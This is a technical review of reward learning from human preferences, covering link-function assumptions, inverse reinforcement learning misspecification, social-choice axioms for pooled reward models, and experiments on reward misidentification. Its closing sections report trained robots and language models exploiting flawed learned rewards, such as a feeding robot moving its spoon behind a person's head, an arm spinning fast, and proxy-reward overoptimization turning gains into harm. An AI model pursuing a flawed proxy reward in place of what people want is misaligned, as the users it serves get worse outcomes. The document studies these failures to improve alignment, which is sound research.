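A reward's shape matters when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose one option is an answer with s = 0.6 for certain, and the other is a coin flip between s = 0 and s = 1. The certain answer has the higher expected reward if the reward is s (0.6 versus 0.5), but the coin flip does if the reward is s² (0.5 versus 0.36). Since a policy assigns probabilities to answers, the two rewards can lead training in different directions.

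Trade-offs between prompts raise the same problem. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) proves that no method can always pick the most preferred language model if its only data is which of two answers people prefer on each prompt. In the paper's example, one model corrects a dangerous medical error, an improvement worth 100, while another makes improvements worth 0.2 on each of two other prompts. The second model wins two of the three comparisons, although the first is far better. Training makes such trade-offs. Whitfill and Slocum tracked 100 validation examples while training a model with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common method that learns from comparisons without a separate reward model. The average loss fell, but 27% of the examples ended with a higher loss than at the start.

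Comparisons between sequences of steps can reveal more. If rewards add up over time and the discount factor is 0.9, a person who is indifferent between one step of type x and two steps of type y must value x at 1.9 times y. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows that noise-free comparisons of this kind determine the reward up to a change of scale in some environments, but only up to an increasing transformation that keeps zero at zero in others.

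Choices between gambles are more informative, as with the gamble test for additivity. If someone is indifferent between a certain s = 0.5 and a gamble with a 25% chance of s = 1 and a 75% chance of s = 0, their reward fits s² rather than s. Skalse and colleagues prove that preferences over all such gambles determine the total reward up to its scale and an additive constant.

### Choice frequencies and the assumed link

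Most preference data come from people who are not perfectly consistent, and how often they choose each answer also gives information about the reward. Under the Bradley–Terry model, if people prefer A to B with probability p, the difference in reward is log(p/(1 − p)). Skalse and colleagues show that with unlimited comparisons following this model, including comparisons between single steps and longer sequences, a designer could recover the reward of every possible step exactly. A designer can therefore learn more from noisy choices than from perfectly consistent ones, though Skalse and colleagues stress that this depends on the precise form of the noise.

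Suppose parents compare tutoring plans that differ only in hours of reading. They prefer one hour to none 73% of the time, and two hours to none 88%. One designer assumes the logistic link, while another assumes a linear link, in which the probability is 0.5 + 0.23 × the difference in reward, capped at 1.

| Hours of reading | Preferred to none | Reward under the logistic link | Reward under the linear link |
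|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 88% | 2 | 1.65 |

Both designers fit the data, but one finds constant returns and the other finds diminishing returns. If a pupil has two hours to divide between two equally valued subjects, the first designer thinks every split is worth 2. The second thinks an hour of each is worth 2 and two hours of one subject are worth 1.65. A more flexible reward model would not show which designer is right, because it would fit the frequencies under either link, and any error in the link would distort the shape of the reward it learned.

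A direct comparison of two hours with one would help, because the logistic designer expects parents to prefer two hours 73% of the time and the other designer expects 65%. Interpreting the result doesn't require knowing the link, as long as the same increasing link applies to every comparison. A result of 73%, the same as for one hour against none, would mean that the second hour adds as much reward as the first, while 65% would mean that it adds less.

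Real data rarely allow such a clean test. Whitfill and Slocum point out that preference datasets typically contain a single judgment of each pair of answers, so nobody observes how often people prefer one answer to the other in any given pair. The designer has to pool judgments of different pairs, and the form of the reward model determines how those judgments are combined.

Choice frequencies also reveal little about the size of large reward differences. Whitfill and Slocum note that nearly everyone prefers an answer without an obvious spelling error, and nearly everyone also prefers accurate medical advice to dangerous advice. Under the logistic link, a reward difference of 5 gives a probability of 99.3% and a difference of 10 gives 99.995%. Distinguishing these probabilities takes hundreds of judgments of the same pair, and occasional lapses of attention would hide the difference.

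Whitfill and Slocum instead propose asking how much people would pay for the better answer. Five annotators gave such figures for more than 25,000 pairs, and reported that this took about 6–10% longer than just choosing. The amounts were more tightly concentrated than a logistic distribution, which Whitfill and Slocum treat as evidence against the Bradley–Terry model. This evidence is weak, because the model assumes logistic noise within each comparison and does not restrict how the true differences vary from one pair to another.

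They also trained one model on the payments and another on plain choices, and the payment-trained model predicted held-out payments with 56% less squared error. This is better evidence that the payments contain extra information, though training on payments gives a model an advantage in predicting them. The method also replaces the assumption about the link with the assumption that each extra dollar is worth the same, and the payments were hypothetical.

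### Learning without knowing the link

Econometricians have long studied choice models with an unknown link. Kallus (2025), in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, applies their approach to language models. The probability that a person prefers answer y₁ to y₀ is

Ψ(h(x, y₁) − h(x, y₀)),

where x is the prompt, h is a score for each answer and Ψ is any increasing function with values between 0 and 1. Econometricians call this a single-index model, because everything about the two answers affects the choice through one number, the difference in h.

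Kallus looks for the policy with the highest average reward among those within a set distance of a reference policy. With the usual measure of distance, the best policy's log-probability for an answer, minus the reference policy's, equals the true reward divided by a constant, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when people compare two answers to the same prompt, and the unknown link absorbs the constant. Each candidate policy therefore implies a score h that Kallus can compare directly with people's choices, without fitting a reward model.

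The guarantees need two main assumptions besides the common link. The set of candidate policies must contain the best one, and any two scores that could explain the same choices under different links must lead to the same policy. Kallus proves that the second assumption holds when there are enough different answers to compare, for essentially the same reason as in the reading example. The difference between the first and third answers is the sum of the two differences in between, and only a change of scale preserves all such sums.

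Kallus proposes three methods:

- **PSPO** finds the best-fitting increasing link for each candidate policy. It approaches the best policy as data accumulate, but Kallus proves no rate.
- **OSPO** estimates the link by regressing choices on differences in score, in a way that makes small errors in the link matter very little. For simple sets of policies, its error shrinks roughly as 1/√n with n comparisons.
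- **RSPO** looks for a policy whose score differences best separate the comparisons that the first answer won from those that the second won. Its guaranteed rate can be much slower for complex sets of policies.

In a simulation with 1,000 comparisons per run, Kallus replaced the logistic link with an average of two logistic curves shifted in opposite directions. All the methods did well when there was no shift. As the shift grew, DPO, which assumes a logistic link, got worse, while OSPO earned the highest reward throughout. A test on a language model with 0.6 billion parameters showed a similar pattern, but it included only four runs, and OSPO and PSPO were less stable than RSPO. Both experiments used choices generated from a known reward, so they test how well the methods work when the link is wrong, but not whether real people's choices fit the model.

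*Sign-SZPO* (Zhang and Ying, 2025) uses even less of the information in people's choices. It makes a small random change to a policy's parameters, collects behaviour from the old and new policies, and asks people which is better. If the new policy wins a majority of the votes, the method moves the parameters in the direction of the change. Otherwise it moves them in the opposite direction. Zhang and Ying assume that the link is smooth, symmetric and strictly increasing, and that the policy's average reward changes smoothly with its parameters. They prove that the method then approaches a policy that no small change would noticeably improve, though a quite different policy might be better.

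The guarantee also depends on how much behaviour people judge at once. Suppose one policy always earns 1, while another earns 10 a fifth of the time and 0 otherwise, averaging 2. If people compare single outcomes under the logistic link, they choose the second policy only about 42% of the time, so the worse policy wins a majority even with unlimited votes. If they compare averages over large batches, they choose the better policy about 73% of the time. Zhang and Ying acknowledge that people may be bad at averaging large batches.

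They tested the method on two simulated robots, with choices generated by a logistic or a linear link. ZPG, an earlier method of theirs, makes similar random changes but uses the logistic link to estimate how much better the new policy is. The table gives the average final reward:

| Method | HalfCheetah, logistic | HalfCheetah, linear | Hopper, logistic | Hopper, linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-SZPO | 1,589 | 1,542 | 3,055 | 3,006 |
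| ZPG | 1,734 | 1,346 | 3,079 | 2,831 |
| DPO, updated during training | 537 | 305 | 1,250 | 1,213 |
| Reward model, then reinforcement learning | 9 | −37 | 195 | 195 |

The correct link function helped ZPG slightly, but a wrong one hurt it more. The reward-model method did badly even with the correct link, so the link was not its main problem.

An unknown link is a different problem from an unknown reward shape. The link turns differences in reward into choices, while the shape turns accuracy and brevity into reward. If a designer weights accuracy and brevity equally, the long, middling and curt answers tie, and every symmetric link predicts a 50% chance for each pair. If people choose the middling answer over the curt one 64% of the time, switching to another symmetric link will not explain the result. Kallus's methods can allow for complex shapes, but only if the set of policies is rich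 enough to imply them. Zhang and Ying need no reward shape because they never fit a reward, but this means the designer gets a policy with no reward to inspect or reuse.

Even a single-index model assumes that choices depend on differences in reward. They might instead depend on ratios, with people choosing A over B with probability r_A/(r_A + r_B). If the reward is accuracy (a) times brevity (b), people choose the middling answer over the curt one with probability 0.36/(0.36 + 0.20), or 64%. Under the logistic link, the additive reward log a + log b gives the same probabilities as this one for every pair. Choice frequencies therefore can't distinguish the two rewards, even though the rewards can rank gambles differently.

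A designer could relax the assumption further by letting the link vary from pair to pair, as long as people choose the better answer more than half the time. This could cover comparisons that are unusually hard to judge. But the designer could then use choice frequencies only to rank answers, not to measure how much better one is than another.

### Inferring rewards from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning needs a behavioural model, an assumption about how a reward leads to behaviour. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) study what happens when that assumption is wrong. Let f be the assumed model and g the real one, so a person with true reward R* behaves as g(R*). For f to be robust to this error, in the worst-case sense given earlier, every reward R with f(R) = g(R*) must be equivalent to R*. The definition also requires that f can produce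 any behaviour that g produces, and that f recovers an equivalent reward when it is correct.

Two rewards can be equivalent because they have the same optimal policies or, more strictly, because they rank all policies identically. Skalse and Abate work out which errors each common model tolerates under both standards:

| Assumed behaviour | Errors that leave the optimal policies right | Errors that leave the full ranking right |
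|---|---|---|
| Optimal: the person takes only the best actions | None | None, and the ranking may be wrong even if the model is correct |
| Boltzmann-rational: an action's probability grows exponentially with its value | Any, if every action has some chance and the best are the most likely | Only the wrong degree of randomness |
| Maximum entropy: the person maximises reward plus a bonus for randomness | No simple description | Only the wrong weight on the bonus |

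The Boltzmann-rational model is fairly robust if the designer only wants the right optimal policies. But none of the three models is robust to a wrong discount rate or wrong dynamics (the probabilities with which actions lead to new states), and the proof of this covers almost any plausible behavioural model.

A designer who assumes a slightly wrong discount factor could infer a reward that ranks options the wrong way round. For example, suppose a traveller can go straight to a destination for a reward of 1 or take a two-step detour worth 0. The traveller, whose discount factor is 0.91, goes straight there, but the designer assumes a discount factor of 0.9. At 0.9, a reward of −180 for the first step of the detour and 200 for the second explains this choice equally well, because the detour is still worth 0.9 × 200 − 180 = 0. At 0.91, that reward makes the detour worth 0.91 × 200 − 180 = 2,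 which is more than the 1 for going straight.

*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that a nearly correct discount rate does not guarantee a nearly correct inferred reward. The paper measures the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0, when they rank all policies identically, to 1, when their rankings are opposite. Unrelated rewards are about 0.5 apart. Any error in the discount rate or the dynamics, however small, makes it impossible to guarantee that the inferred reward is less than 0.5 from the true one.

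Their example for dynamics is a grid on which a person may slip diagonally. One reward gives 1 for any move to the right, straight or diagonal, while another gives −1 for a straight move and 2 for a diagonal one. If a person who tries to move right is equally likely to go straight or along either diagonal, both rewards average 1. Without slipping, the person always goes straight, so the first reward gives 1 and the second gives −1.

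These results cover the worst case over every possible reward, so a single counterexample is enough to break a guarantee. The traveller's alternative reward includes rewards about 200 times as large as the one for going straight. If every step's reward had to lie between -10 and 10, the same trick could change the value of the detour by at most 0.1. The results matter when the designer wants to know what the person values or to use the reward elsewhere. They matter less for imitation, because a system that plans with the same wrong discount rate in the same environment will still copy the behaviour.

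Learning the behavioural model from data doesn't easily solve the problem. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* cites a proof by Armstrong and Mindermann that learning the reward and the behavioural model jointly from one data set, with a preference for simple combinations, always allows degenerate solutions.

### What a linear form adds

If a designer assumes the reward is a weighted sum of accuracy and brevity, rankings become much more informative. If people are just willing to give up 0.2 of brevity for 0.1 more accuracy, the weight on accuracy must be twice the weight on brevity, and only the overall scale remains unknown. The assumption helps even when the link varies from pair to pair, though Kallus notes that a score much more complex than a linear one generally cannot be identified in this case.

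The square of the same weighted sum fits every ranking equally well, and is excluded only because the designer left it out of the family. If people's willingness to trade brevity for accuracy changed from answer to answer, that would be evidence against a weighted sum of the two. Even if it never changed, the curvature of the total would still be unknown.

Assuming that a reward is linear may not help to identify it from behaviour. Skalse and Abate show that restricting the possible rewards leaves their positive results largely intact, but their negative results may no longer hold if the restriction removes every counterexample. If the traveller's reward has a separate feature for each step of each route, both rewards in the example are linear, so the ambiguity remains. If the only feature is the number of steps and the traveller dislikes steps, going straight is better at any discount rate.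 Using only this feature removes the ambiguity, but this is safe only if the true reward depends on nothing else. If the traveller takes the detour for the scenery, the model can explain the choice only as a liking for extra steps.

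## Fitting one linear reward to people who disagree

In the examples so far, each designer tries to learn a single set of preferences, but companies usually fit one reward model to judgments from many people. Even if every person's reward is exactly linear in the measured features, the best-fitting linear reward can reverse a preference they all share.

### Many voters, one set of weights

Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, call this situation linear social choice, after social choice theory, which studies how to combine individual preferences into a collective decision. Each person, or voter, has their own weights and ranks answers by a weighted sum of each answer's features. The designer sees the features and the rankings but not the weights, and must choose one set of weights for everyone.

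Ge and colleagues judge the result by two requirements from voting theory:

- **Pareto optimality:** if every voter prefers one answer to another, the fitted reward must rank it higher.
- **Pairwise majority consistency:** if some ranking agrees with the majority on every pair, and a linear reward can produce that ranking, the fitted reward must produce it.

Every standard voting rule satisfies the first requirement, but only some satisfy the second.

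Most fitting methods choose the weights that minimise the total loss over all comparisons. The loss for each comparison depends on x, the reward of the rejected answer minus the reward of the chosen one. For the Bradley–Terry model, the loss is log(1 + e^x). Ge and colleagues prove that if some value of x gives a lower loss than x = 0, and the loss function is either strictly convex or convex and never decreasing, then there are answers and voters for which the fitted reward violates both requirements.

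Suppose 80% of users care only about accuracy, 20% care only about brevity, and every user compares every pair of these four answers:

| Answer | Accuracy | Brevity | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.10 | −0.19 |
| B | 0.40 | 0.50 | −1.09 |
| C | 0.32 | 0.92 | −2.02 |
| D | 0.30 | 0.90 | −1.98 |

The larger group ranks the options A, B, C, D, and the smaller group ranks them C, D, B, A. Everyone prefers C to D, because C is more accurate and briefer. But the best Bradley–Terry fit has a weight of 0.04 on accuracy and −2.21 on brevity, so D scores higher than C. This violates Pareto optimality. It also violates pairwise majority consistency, because a reward for accuracy alone would have matched the majority on every pair.

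The groups disagree about the other five pairs, and in each, 80% of users prefer the more accurate answer. The predicted probabilities come closest to 80% when A, B and the two short answers have roughly evenly spaced rewards. Accuracy is unevenly spaced (0.9, 0.4 and about 0.3), while brevity is evenly spaced (0.1, 0.5 and about 0.9). A penalty on brevity therefore fits the five disputed pairs better than a bonus for accuracy. The comparison between C and D has little influence because their features are so similar.

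The linear form is correct for every user here, and a fit to either group alone would rank all four answers as that group does. The fit fails because it combines the groups. These users also choose without noise, while the Bradley–Terry model assumes noisy choices, but changing the link function would not solve the problem in general because the theorem covers many other losses.

### A limited budget for the weights

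*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) explains the failure with an even smaller example, involving one voter and three answers. For instance, the answers could have features P = (1, 0), Q = (0, 0) and R = (−0.1, 0.1), and the voter's weights could be (0.5, 1). The voter then values P at 0.5, Q at 0 and R at 0.05, and so ranks them P, R, Q.

Suppose the designer fits a Bradley–Terry model but requires the weight vector to have length 1. The best weights are about (1.00, 0.06), which give R a reward of −0.09 and Q a reward of 0, so the fit reverses their order. The voter's own weights, rescaled to length 1, are (0.45, 0.89). They rank all three answers correctly, but their total loss is 1.68 instead of 1.34 because they give P a much smaller lead.

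Hollender and Kraiczy compare the limit on length to a budget. Answer P differs greatly from Q and R, mostly in the first feature, so putting weight on that feature improves the fit to two comparisons at once. Q and R are so similar that ranking them correctly hardly reduces the loss.

Without the limit, the designer could multiply the voter's weights by a large number and bring the loss as close to zero as desired. This doesn't work when voters disagree, because a large difference in reward between two disputed answers causes a large loss for the voters who prefer the lower-scoring one. Disagreement therefore limits the weights even if the designer doesn't, as in the example with four answers.

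### Spreading out the comparisons

One remedy is to change the data. A linear voter's choice between two answers depends only on the difference between the answers' feature vectors. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that if these differences cover all directions uniformly and have the same length, a linear reward fitted with Bradley–Terry or a similar loss satisfies Pareto optimality. The only condition on the voters is that at least two have weights pointing in different directions. The guarantee also covers pairs of answers that are not in the data.

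The proof relies on symmetry. With such data, each voter's loss depends only on the length of the fitted weights and their angle to the voter's own weights. If the fitted weights reversed a unanimous preference, rotating them towards the direction that everyone prefers would bring them closer to every voter's weights. This would reduce the total loss, so they could not have been the best fit.

Uniform directions alone are not enough, since Hollender and Kraiczy also construct a violation in which only the lengths vary. Designers can equalise the lengths by rescaling each difference before fitting. In the example with four answers, rescaling alone makes C score higher than D. Covering all directions is harder and may require new comparisons, especially when a language model's hidden state has thousands of entries.

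Pairwise majority consistency can still fail with perfectly uniform data, but Hollender and Kraiczy question whether it is desirable in that case. With two groups of voters, it would require the weights to jump from one group's preferred weights to the other's as the first group's share passed 50%. A compromise that shifted gradually might be better.

### More flexible rewards

Making the reward more flexible does not always fix the problem. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that polynomials of any fixed degree can still violate both requirements, even with only two features, three voters and linear individual rewards. For degree k, their proof uses k(k + 1) + 2 answers, which is 4 for a linear reward and 112 for degree 10.

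In the proof, one group of voters wants only more of the first feature and the other wants only more of the second. Hollender and Kraiczy position the answers so that exactly one polynomial of the given degree minimises the loss, and this polynomial penalises both features. They then copy one answer and slightly increase both features in the copy. Every voter prefers the copy to the original, but the best-fitting polynomial gives it a lower reward.

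They prove a similar result for neural networks with one hidden layer. For any fixed width of at least two, the best-fitting network can violate Pareto optimality under some finite limit on the size of its parameters. They conjecture that the same is true of deeper networks and of transformers with a fixed architecture.

These proofs fix the form first and then construct data on which it fails, so a more flexible form may still help on a given data set. The most flexible reward model gives every answer its own independent score. With unlimited comparisons, fitting this model by Bradley–Terry ranks the answers by their Borda scores, where an answer's Borda score is the probability that a randomly chosen voter prefers it to a randomly chosen alternative. Siththaranjan and colleagues brought this result to the study of reward models, and Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) review it in *AI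 Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*.

At the best fit, an answer's average predicted probability of winning equals its actual win rate. Otherwise, changing the answer's reward slightly would reduce the loss. Since the predicted probability rises with the reward, answers with higher win rates get higher rewards.

In the example with four answers, the win rates against the other three are 80% for A, 60% for B, 47% for C and 13% for D, so C now ranks above D. Whenever everyone prefers one answer to another, the preferred answer has the higher win rate, so this fully flexible fit satisfies Pareto optimality.

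It doesn't satisfy pairwise majority consistency, though. Suppose 60% of users rank three answers X, Y, Z and the other 40% rank them Y, Z, X. Y wins 40% of its comparisons with X and all of its comparisons with Z, for an average of 70%. X wins 60% of its comparisons with Y and 60% with Z. Y therefore gets the highest reward, even though most users rank X first. If the designer removed Z from the data, X would get the highest reward. Halpern and colleagues discuss a related problem in language-model data, where including several near-copies of one answer can change the rewards of other answers.

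Some disagreements do not fit any single reward. Suppose three equal groups of users rank three answers as X > Y > Z, Y > Z > X, and Z > X > Y. Then two-thirds of users prefer X to Y, two-thirds prefer Y to Z, and two-thirds prefer Z to X. To match these frequencies, a Bradley–Terry reward would have to fall by log 2 from X to Y, from Y to Z, and from Z back to X, which is impossible.

Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, argue that richer features can expose more of these cycles. They split a reward model's avoidable loss into two parts, one from treating different answers as identical and one from inconsistencies that no single reward can represent. In tests that included joke ratings and sushi rankings, the first part fell and the second rose as they added features. The total was often lowest with an intermediate number of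 features.

This isn't a reason to prefer poorer features if the designer has enough data and can find the best fit. A linear reward with richer features can give the extra ones zero weight, so its lowest achievable loss on the whole population cannot be higher. Any rise in total loss must come from how the reward was fitted or from restrictions on it.

### Fitting methods that respect majorities

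Ge and colleagues first tried a loss that counts only the majority's choice on each pair. It satisfies pairwise majority consistency, but they prove that every rule using only majority choices can violate Pareto optimality if it must produce a linear reward. When no linear reward agrees with every majority, such a rule must contradict at least one, and it treats a unanimous preference the same as a 51% majority.

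Their alternative is called leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality. An answer's Copeland score is the number of other answers that it beats by majority vote. The rule works as follows:

1. Consider only rankings that a linear reward can produce and that respect every unanimous preference.
2. Put in first place the answer with the highest Copeland score among those that can come first in such a ranking.
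3. Fill each later place in the same way, keeping the earlier places fixed.

Ge and colleagues prove that this rule satisfies both requirements. It also ranks an answer first whenever more than half of voters do. In the example with four answers, it gives the accuracy group's ranking, A, B, C, D.

The rule is only a partial replacement for Bradley–Terry fitting, because it determines the order of the answers but not the distances between their rewards, which matter in training. The rule's ranking also matches the 80% group's ranking entirely, and would do the same for a 51% group.

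Ge and colleagues assume that each voter's ranking comes from a linear reward. Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, drop this assumption and measure how far the reward has to depart from linearity. In their example, three answers score 0, 1 and 2 on a single feature. A linear reward can rank them only in that order or in reverse, which gives two of the six possible rankings.

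Nasipuri and colleagues therefore add a separate correction to each answer's reward, called slack:

r(y) = w · φ(y) + s_y.

The designer can rank the middle answer first, the answer that scores 2 second, and the one that scores 0 last by using a weight of 1 and giving the middle answer a slack just above 1. The method finds the smallest sum of absolute slacks that satisfies the two requirements by a chosen margin, with every weight between −1 and 1. If majority preferences form cycles, it drops enough of them to break the cycles but keeps every unanimous preference. A linear reward is enough if the total slack is zero, but a positive total doesn't prove that a linear reward would fail, because the margin may be too large for the permitted weights.

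Slack is no help with new answers, since the designer has no correction for them. Nasipuri and colleagues therefore use only the linear part in practice, and offer a second version of the method that also penalises the linear part's own mistakes. They tested it on data in which groups of five people each ranked four statements about a topic under deliberation. With 500 topics and 768 features, the results were:

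| Share of preferences reversed | Bradley–Terry | Second slack method |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimous | 2.24% | 0.44% |
| Other majority | 22.71% | 1.72% |
| All | 17.51% | 1.39% |

Nasipuri and colleagues report the overall improvement as 16.12%, meaning percentage points. In relative terms, the number of reversals fell by about 92%.

The comparison probably overstates the method's advantage. Nasipuri and colleagues counted reversals on the same pairs they used for fitting, and 768 weights can fit 2,000 statements closely without predicting new judgments well. When they reduced the features to 500, Bradley–Terry reversed 20.5% of preferences and the slack method reversed 13.3%. With 150 features, the figures were 25.7% and 23.5%. Bradley–Terry reversed fewer unanimous preferences than the slack method in five of the eight tests with reduced features. They also kept the Bradley–Terry weights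 between −1 and 1, and a limit of this kind causes the reversal in Hollender and Kraiczy's example with one voter.

### How often the violations matter

The theorems show that violations are possible but don't show that they are common. Halpern and colleagues acknowledge that unanimity is unlikely in practice. If each person independently has a 90% chance of preferring the better answer, five people will all prefer it 59% of the time, but fifty people will only about 0.5% of the time. As Whitfill and Slocum observed, preference datasets typically contain only one judgment of each pair, so the designer usually can't tell which preferences are unanimous.

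Unanimity is more common in small groups. The percentages in the deliberation study imply that about a quarter of the preferences it counted were unanimous. Bradley–Terry reversed 2.24% of these, or roughly one in 180 of all the preferences counted. It disagreed with majorities far more often, but those disagreements are less clearly mistakes, since a compromise between groups may have to go against some majorities.

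Hollender and Kraiczy think Pareto optimality matters more when the voters are a few principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, instead of many people. A violation then means one answer can be better than another on every principle and still get a lower reward. This can happen when the designer learns the weights from pooled comparisons, but not when the designer adds up the scores for each principle with positive weights.

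Ge and colleagues' theorem also assumes fixed features, whereas language-model training often adjusts them along with the final weights.

Even a rare violation can matter if a system maximises the fitted reward. In the example with four answers, C and D differ in reward by only 0.04, so confusing them does little harm. But the same weights apply to answers that nobody has compared. A new answer with an accuracy of 0.1 and a brevity of 0 would get a reward of about 0, higher than A's −0.19, even though A is more accurate and briefer. A system that could write this answer would choose it over A, although every user would prefer A.

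## Experiments comparing simple and flexible reward models

Making a reward model more flexible usually changes other things, such as its features, its number of parameters or the amount of data it needs. Few experiments isolate the effect of flexibility, and many measure only how well the model predicts. The most informative experiments also maximise the fitted reward and measure the resulting behaviour.

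### A golfing robot

In *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning*, Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues (2020) had ten people teach a robot to play a version of mini-golf. Each person assigned scores from 2 to 9 to eight targets. The robot could vary only the speed and angle of its shot and had no information about where the targets were. It showed people pairs of shots and learned from which one they said was better.

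One reward model was linear in speed and angle. The other was a Gaussian process, which has no fixed formula and assumes only that similar shots have similar rewards. Each model learned from 15 comparisons, which the robot chose either at random or to be as informative as possible. The robot then played the shot with the highest learned reward, and the person rated it from 1 to 9.

| Reward model | Choice of comparisons | Correct predictions | Rating of the best shot |
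|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Informative | 62% | 3.4 |
| Gaussian process | Random | 62% | 5.1 |
| Gaussian process | Informative | 74% | 6.9 |

With equally well-chosen comparisons, the flexible model did better than the linear one on both measures. The linear model had only two weights to estimate, but even with so little data, this did not make up for its wrong shape. A linear reward is always highest for an extreme shot, so the linear model worked only for people whose favourite target was near the edge.

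The first two rows suggest that two models can predict equally well but differ when the robot maximises them. This evidence is weak because each person answered only five test questions and the paper doesn't report whether the gap between 3.4 and 5.1 is statistically significant.

A linear reward model could have represented people's scores if its features had included the distance from each shot to each target, but someone would have had to tell the robot where the targets were.

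Bıyık and colleagues also ran simulations with up to 200 comparisons, measuring only how well the models predicted. The Gaussian process predicted better when the true reward was quadratic. When it was linear, the linear model learned faster, but the Gaussian process caught up. The extra flexibility was therefore a disadvantage mainly when there was little data, though Gaussian processes need a lot of computation when there are many features.

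### Missing and misleading features

A robot may be able to detect that it is missing a feature. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020) proposes that a robot estimate how well any objective it can represent explains a person's actions, and use that estimate to decide how to learn from them. Suppose someone keeps pushing a robot arm away from a laptop, but the robot's features cover only the arm's speed and height. No weights on those features explain the pushes, so the robot should not revise its weights much. Ordinary uncertainty about the weights would not reveal the poor fit, because it only compares the available objectives with one another.

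The paper tests the method on a robot arm, using both demonstrations and physical corrections. A poor fit is an ambiguous warning because a careless person or a wrong functional form can also cause it. A good fit doesn't prove that the reward is right.

Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, fitted neural networks to as many as 52,326 simulated comparisons and then trained robots on the learned rewards for a million steps. In the three main tasks, a simulated robot had to reach a target, feed a person or scratch an itch. With the largest data set, the results were:

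| Task | Correct on new comparisons | Success with the learned reward | Success with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

The training algorithm was not to blame, because the learned rewards gave higher scores to these failing policies than to the successful ones.

The feeding robot moved its spoon past the person's mouth and behind their head. The true reward falls with distance from the mouth in either direction, but in nearly all the training examples the spoon was in front of the face, where a straight line fits about as well. The network learned a nearly constant slope and extended it past the mouth, so the predicted reward kept rising behind the head. A flexible model can therefore learn an almost linear reward if the training data contain few examples that a straight line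 fits poorly.

More data of the same kind helped some tasks much more than others. Increasing the number of comparisons from 780 to 52,326 raised success at feeding from 5.7% to 60.3%, but success at scratching only from 0% to 1.3%. In the reaching task, success rose from 4% to 10%, yet the average true reward fell from −13.3 to −42.7, because the robot learned to spin its arm very fast. Spinning was slightly correlated with success in the training data. The true reward doesn't depend on joint angles and speeds, and removing them from the reward model's inputs greatly improved the result.

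Adding or removing relevant features also had large effects. In a separate feeding experiment, the robot succeeded 97.3% of the time when the reward model had all the relevant information and 4.0% of the time when it had none about where the food went. A robot trained on the true reward succeeded 99.0% of the time without seeing the food. The policy therefore did not need this information, but the reward model needed it to learn what the comparisons were based on.

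In the scratching task, the reward model's inputs contained enough information to determine whether the robot had scratched the itch. Even so, using a larger network, adding data and removing irrelevant inputs did not produce a successful policy. Adding one feature that recorded whether the robot had just made a scratching motion greatly improved performance. A network that can represent a useful feature may still fail to learn it from comparisons.

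Tien and colleagues also measured how far each learned reward was from the true one. When a relevant feature was missing, the distance on the training data predicted the robot's poor performance, which supports using poor fit as a warning. But a designer can't calculate this distance without the true reward, and the warning failed for other problems. For example, rewards trained on comparisons with random errors were closer to the true reward on the training data than rewards trained without errors, but further from it on the behaviour that maximising them produced.

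### More parameters and more data

Enlarging the network had the same misleading effect. On a scale where zero means two rewards are equivalent, a larger network reduced the distance from 0.233 to 0.210 on the training data, but increased it from 0.598 to 0.707 on the behaviour the robot learned. Performance improved steadily with network size only in the feeding task with the most data. In the reaching task with the same amount of data, performance improved at first and then fell below that of the smallest network. With 780 comparisons, larger networks generally did worse.

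Language-model experiments have been more favourable to large reward models. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced human judges with a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model to measure the true reward exactly. They trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on 90,000 comparisons labelled by the gold model, then optimised a language model against each proxy.

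They measured optimisation by d, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the distribution of answers has moved from the original. When the system generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, the gain in gold reward is approximately

R(d) = d(α − βd).

Here α is the initial rate of improvement and β determines how quickly improvement turns into harm. The gain peaks at d = α/(2β), where it equals α²/(4β), and returns to zero at twice that distance. β was smaller for larger proxies. If α stays the same, halving β doubles the peak gain and the distance at which it occurs. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000. For reinforcement learning, log d replaces the second d, and β is again smaller for larger proxies.

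The experiments also varied the amount of training data. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Beyond that, all improved, and the larger ones generally improved faster. Using four times as much data helped substantially, but training on the same data four times made no difference. There was weak evidence that proxies with the same prediction error on new comparisons were equally robust to optimisation, regardless of their size or how much data they were trained on.

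Gao and colleagues' finding conflicts with Tien and colleagues' results, in which prediction accuracy was a poor guide and extra capacity often did harm. Differences in design may explain this. Gao and colleagues used pretrained language models, so a larger proxy probably also had better features, while Tien and colleagues trained networks from scratch on a fixed list of inputs. Gao and colleagues also took their comparisons from the model they were going to optimise. Their gold model had the same architecture as the proxies, which may have made its preferences unusually easy for a large proxy to learn.

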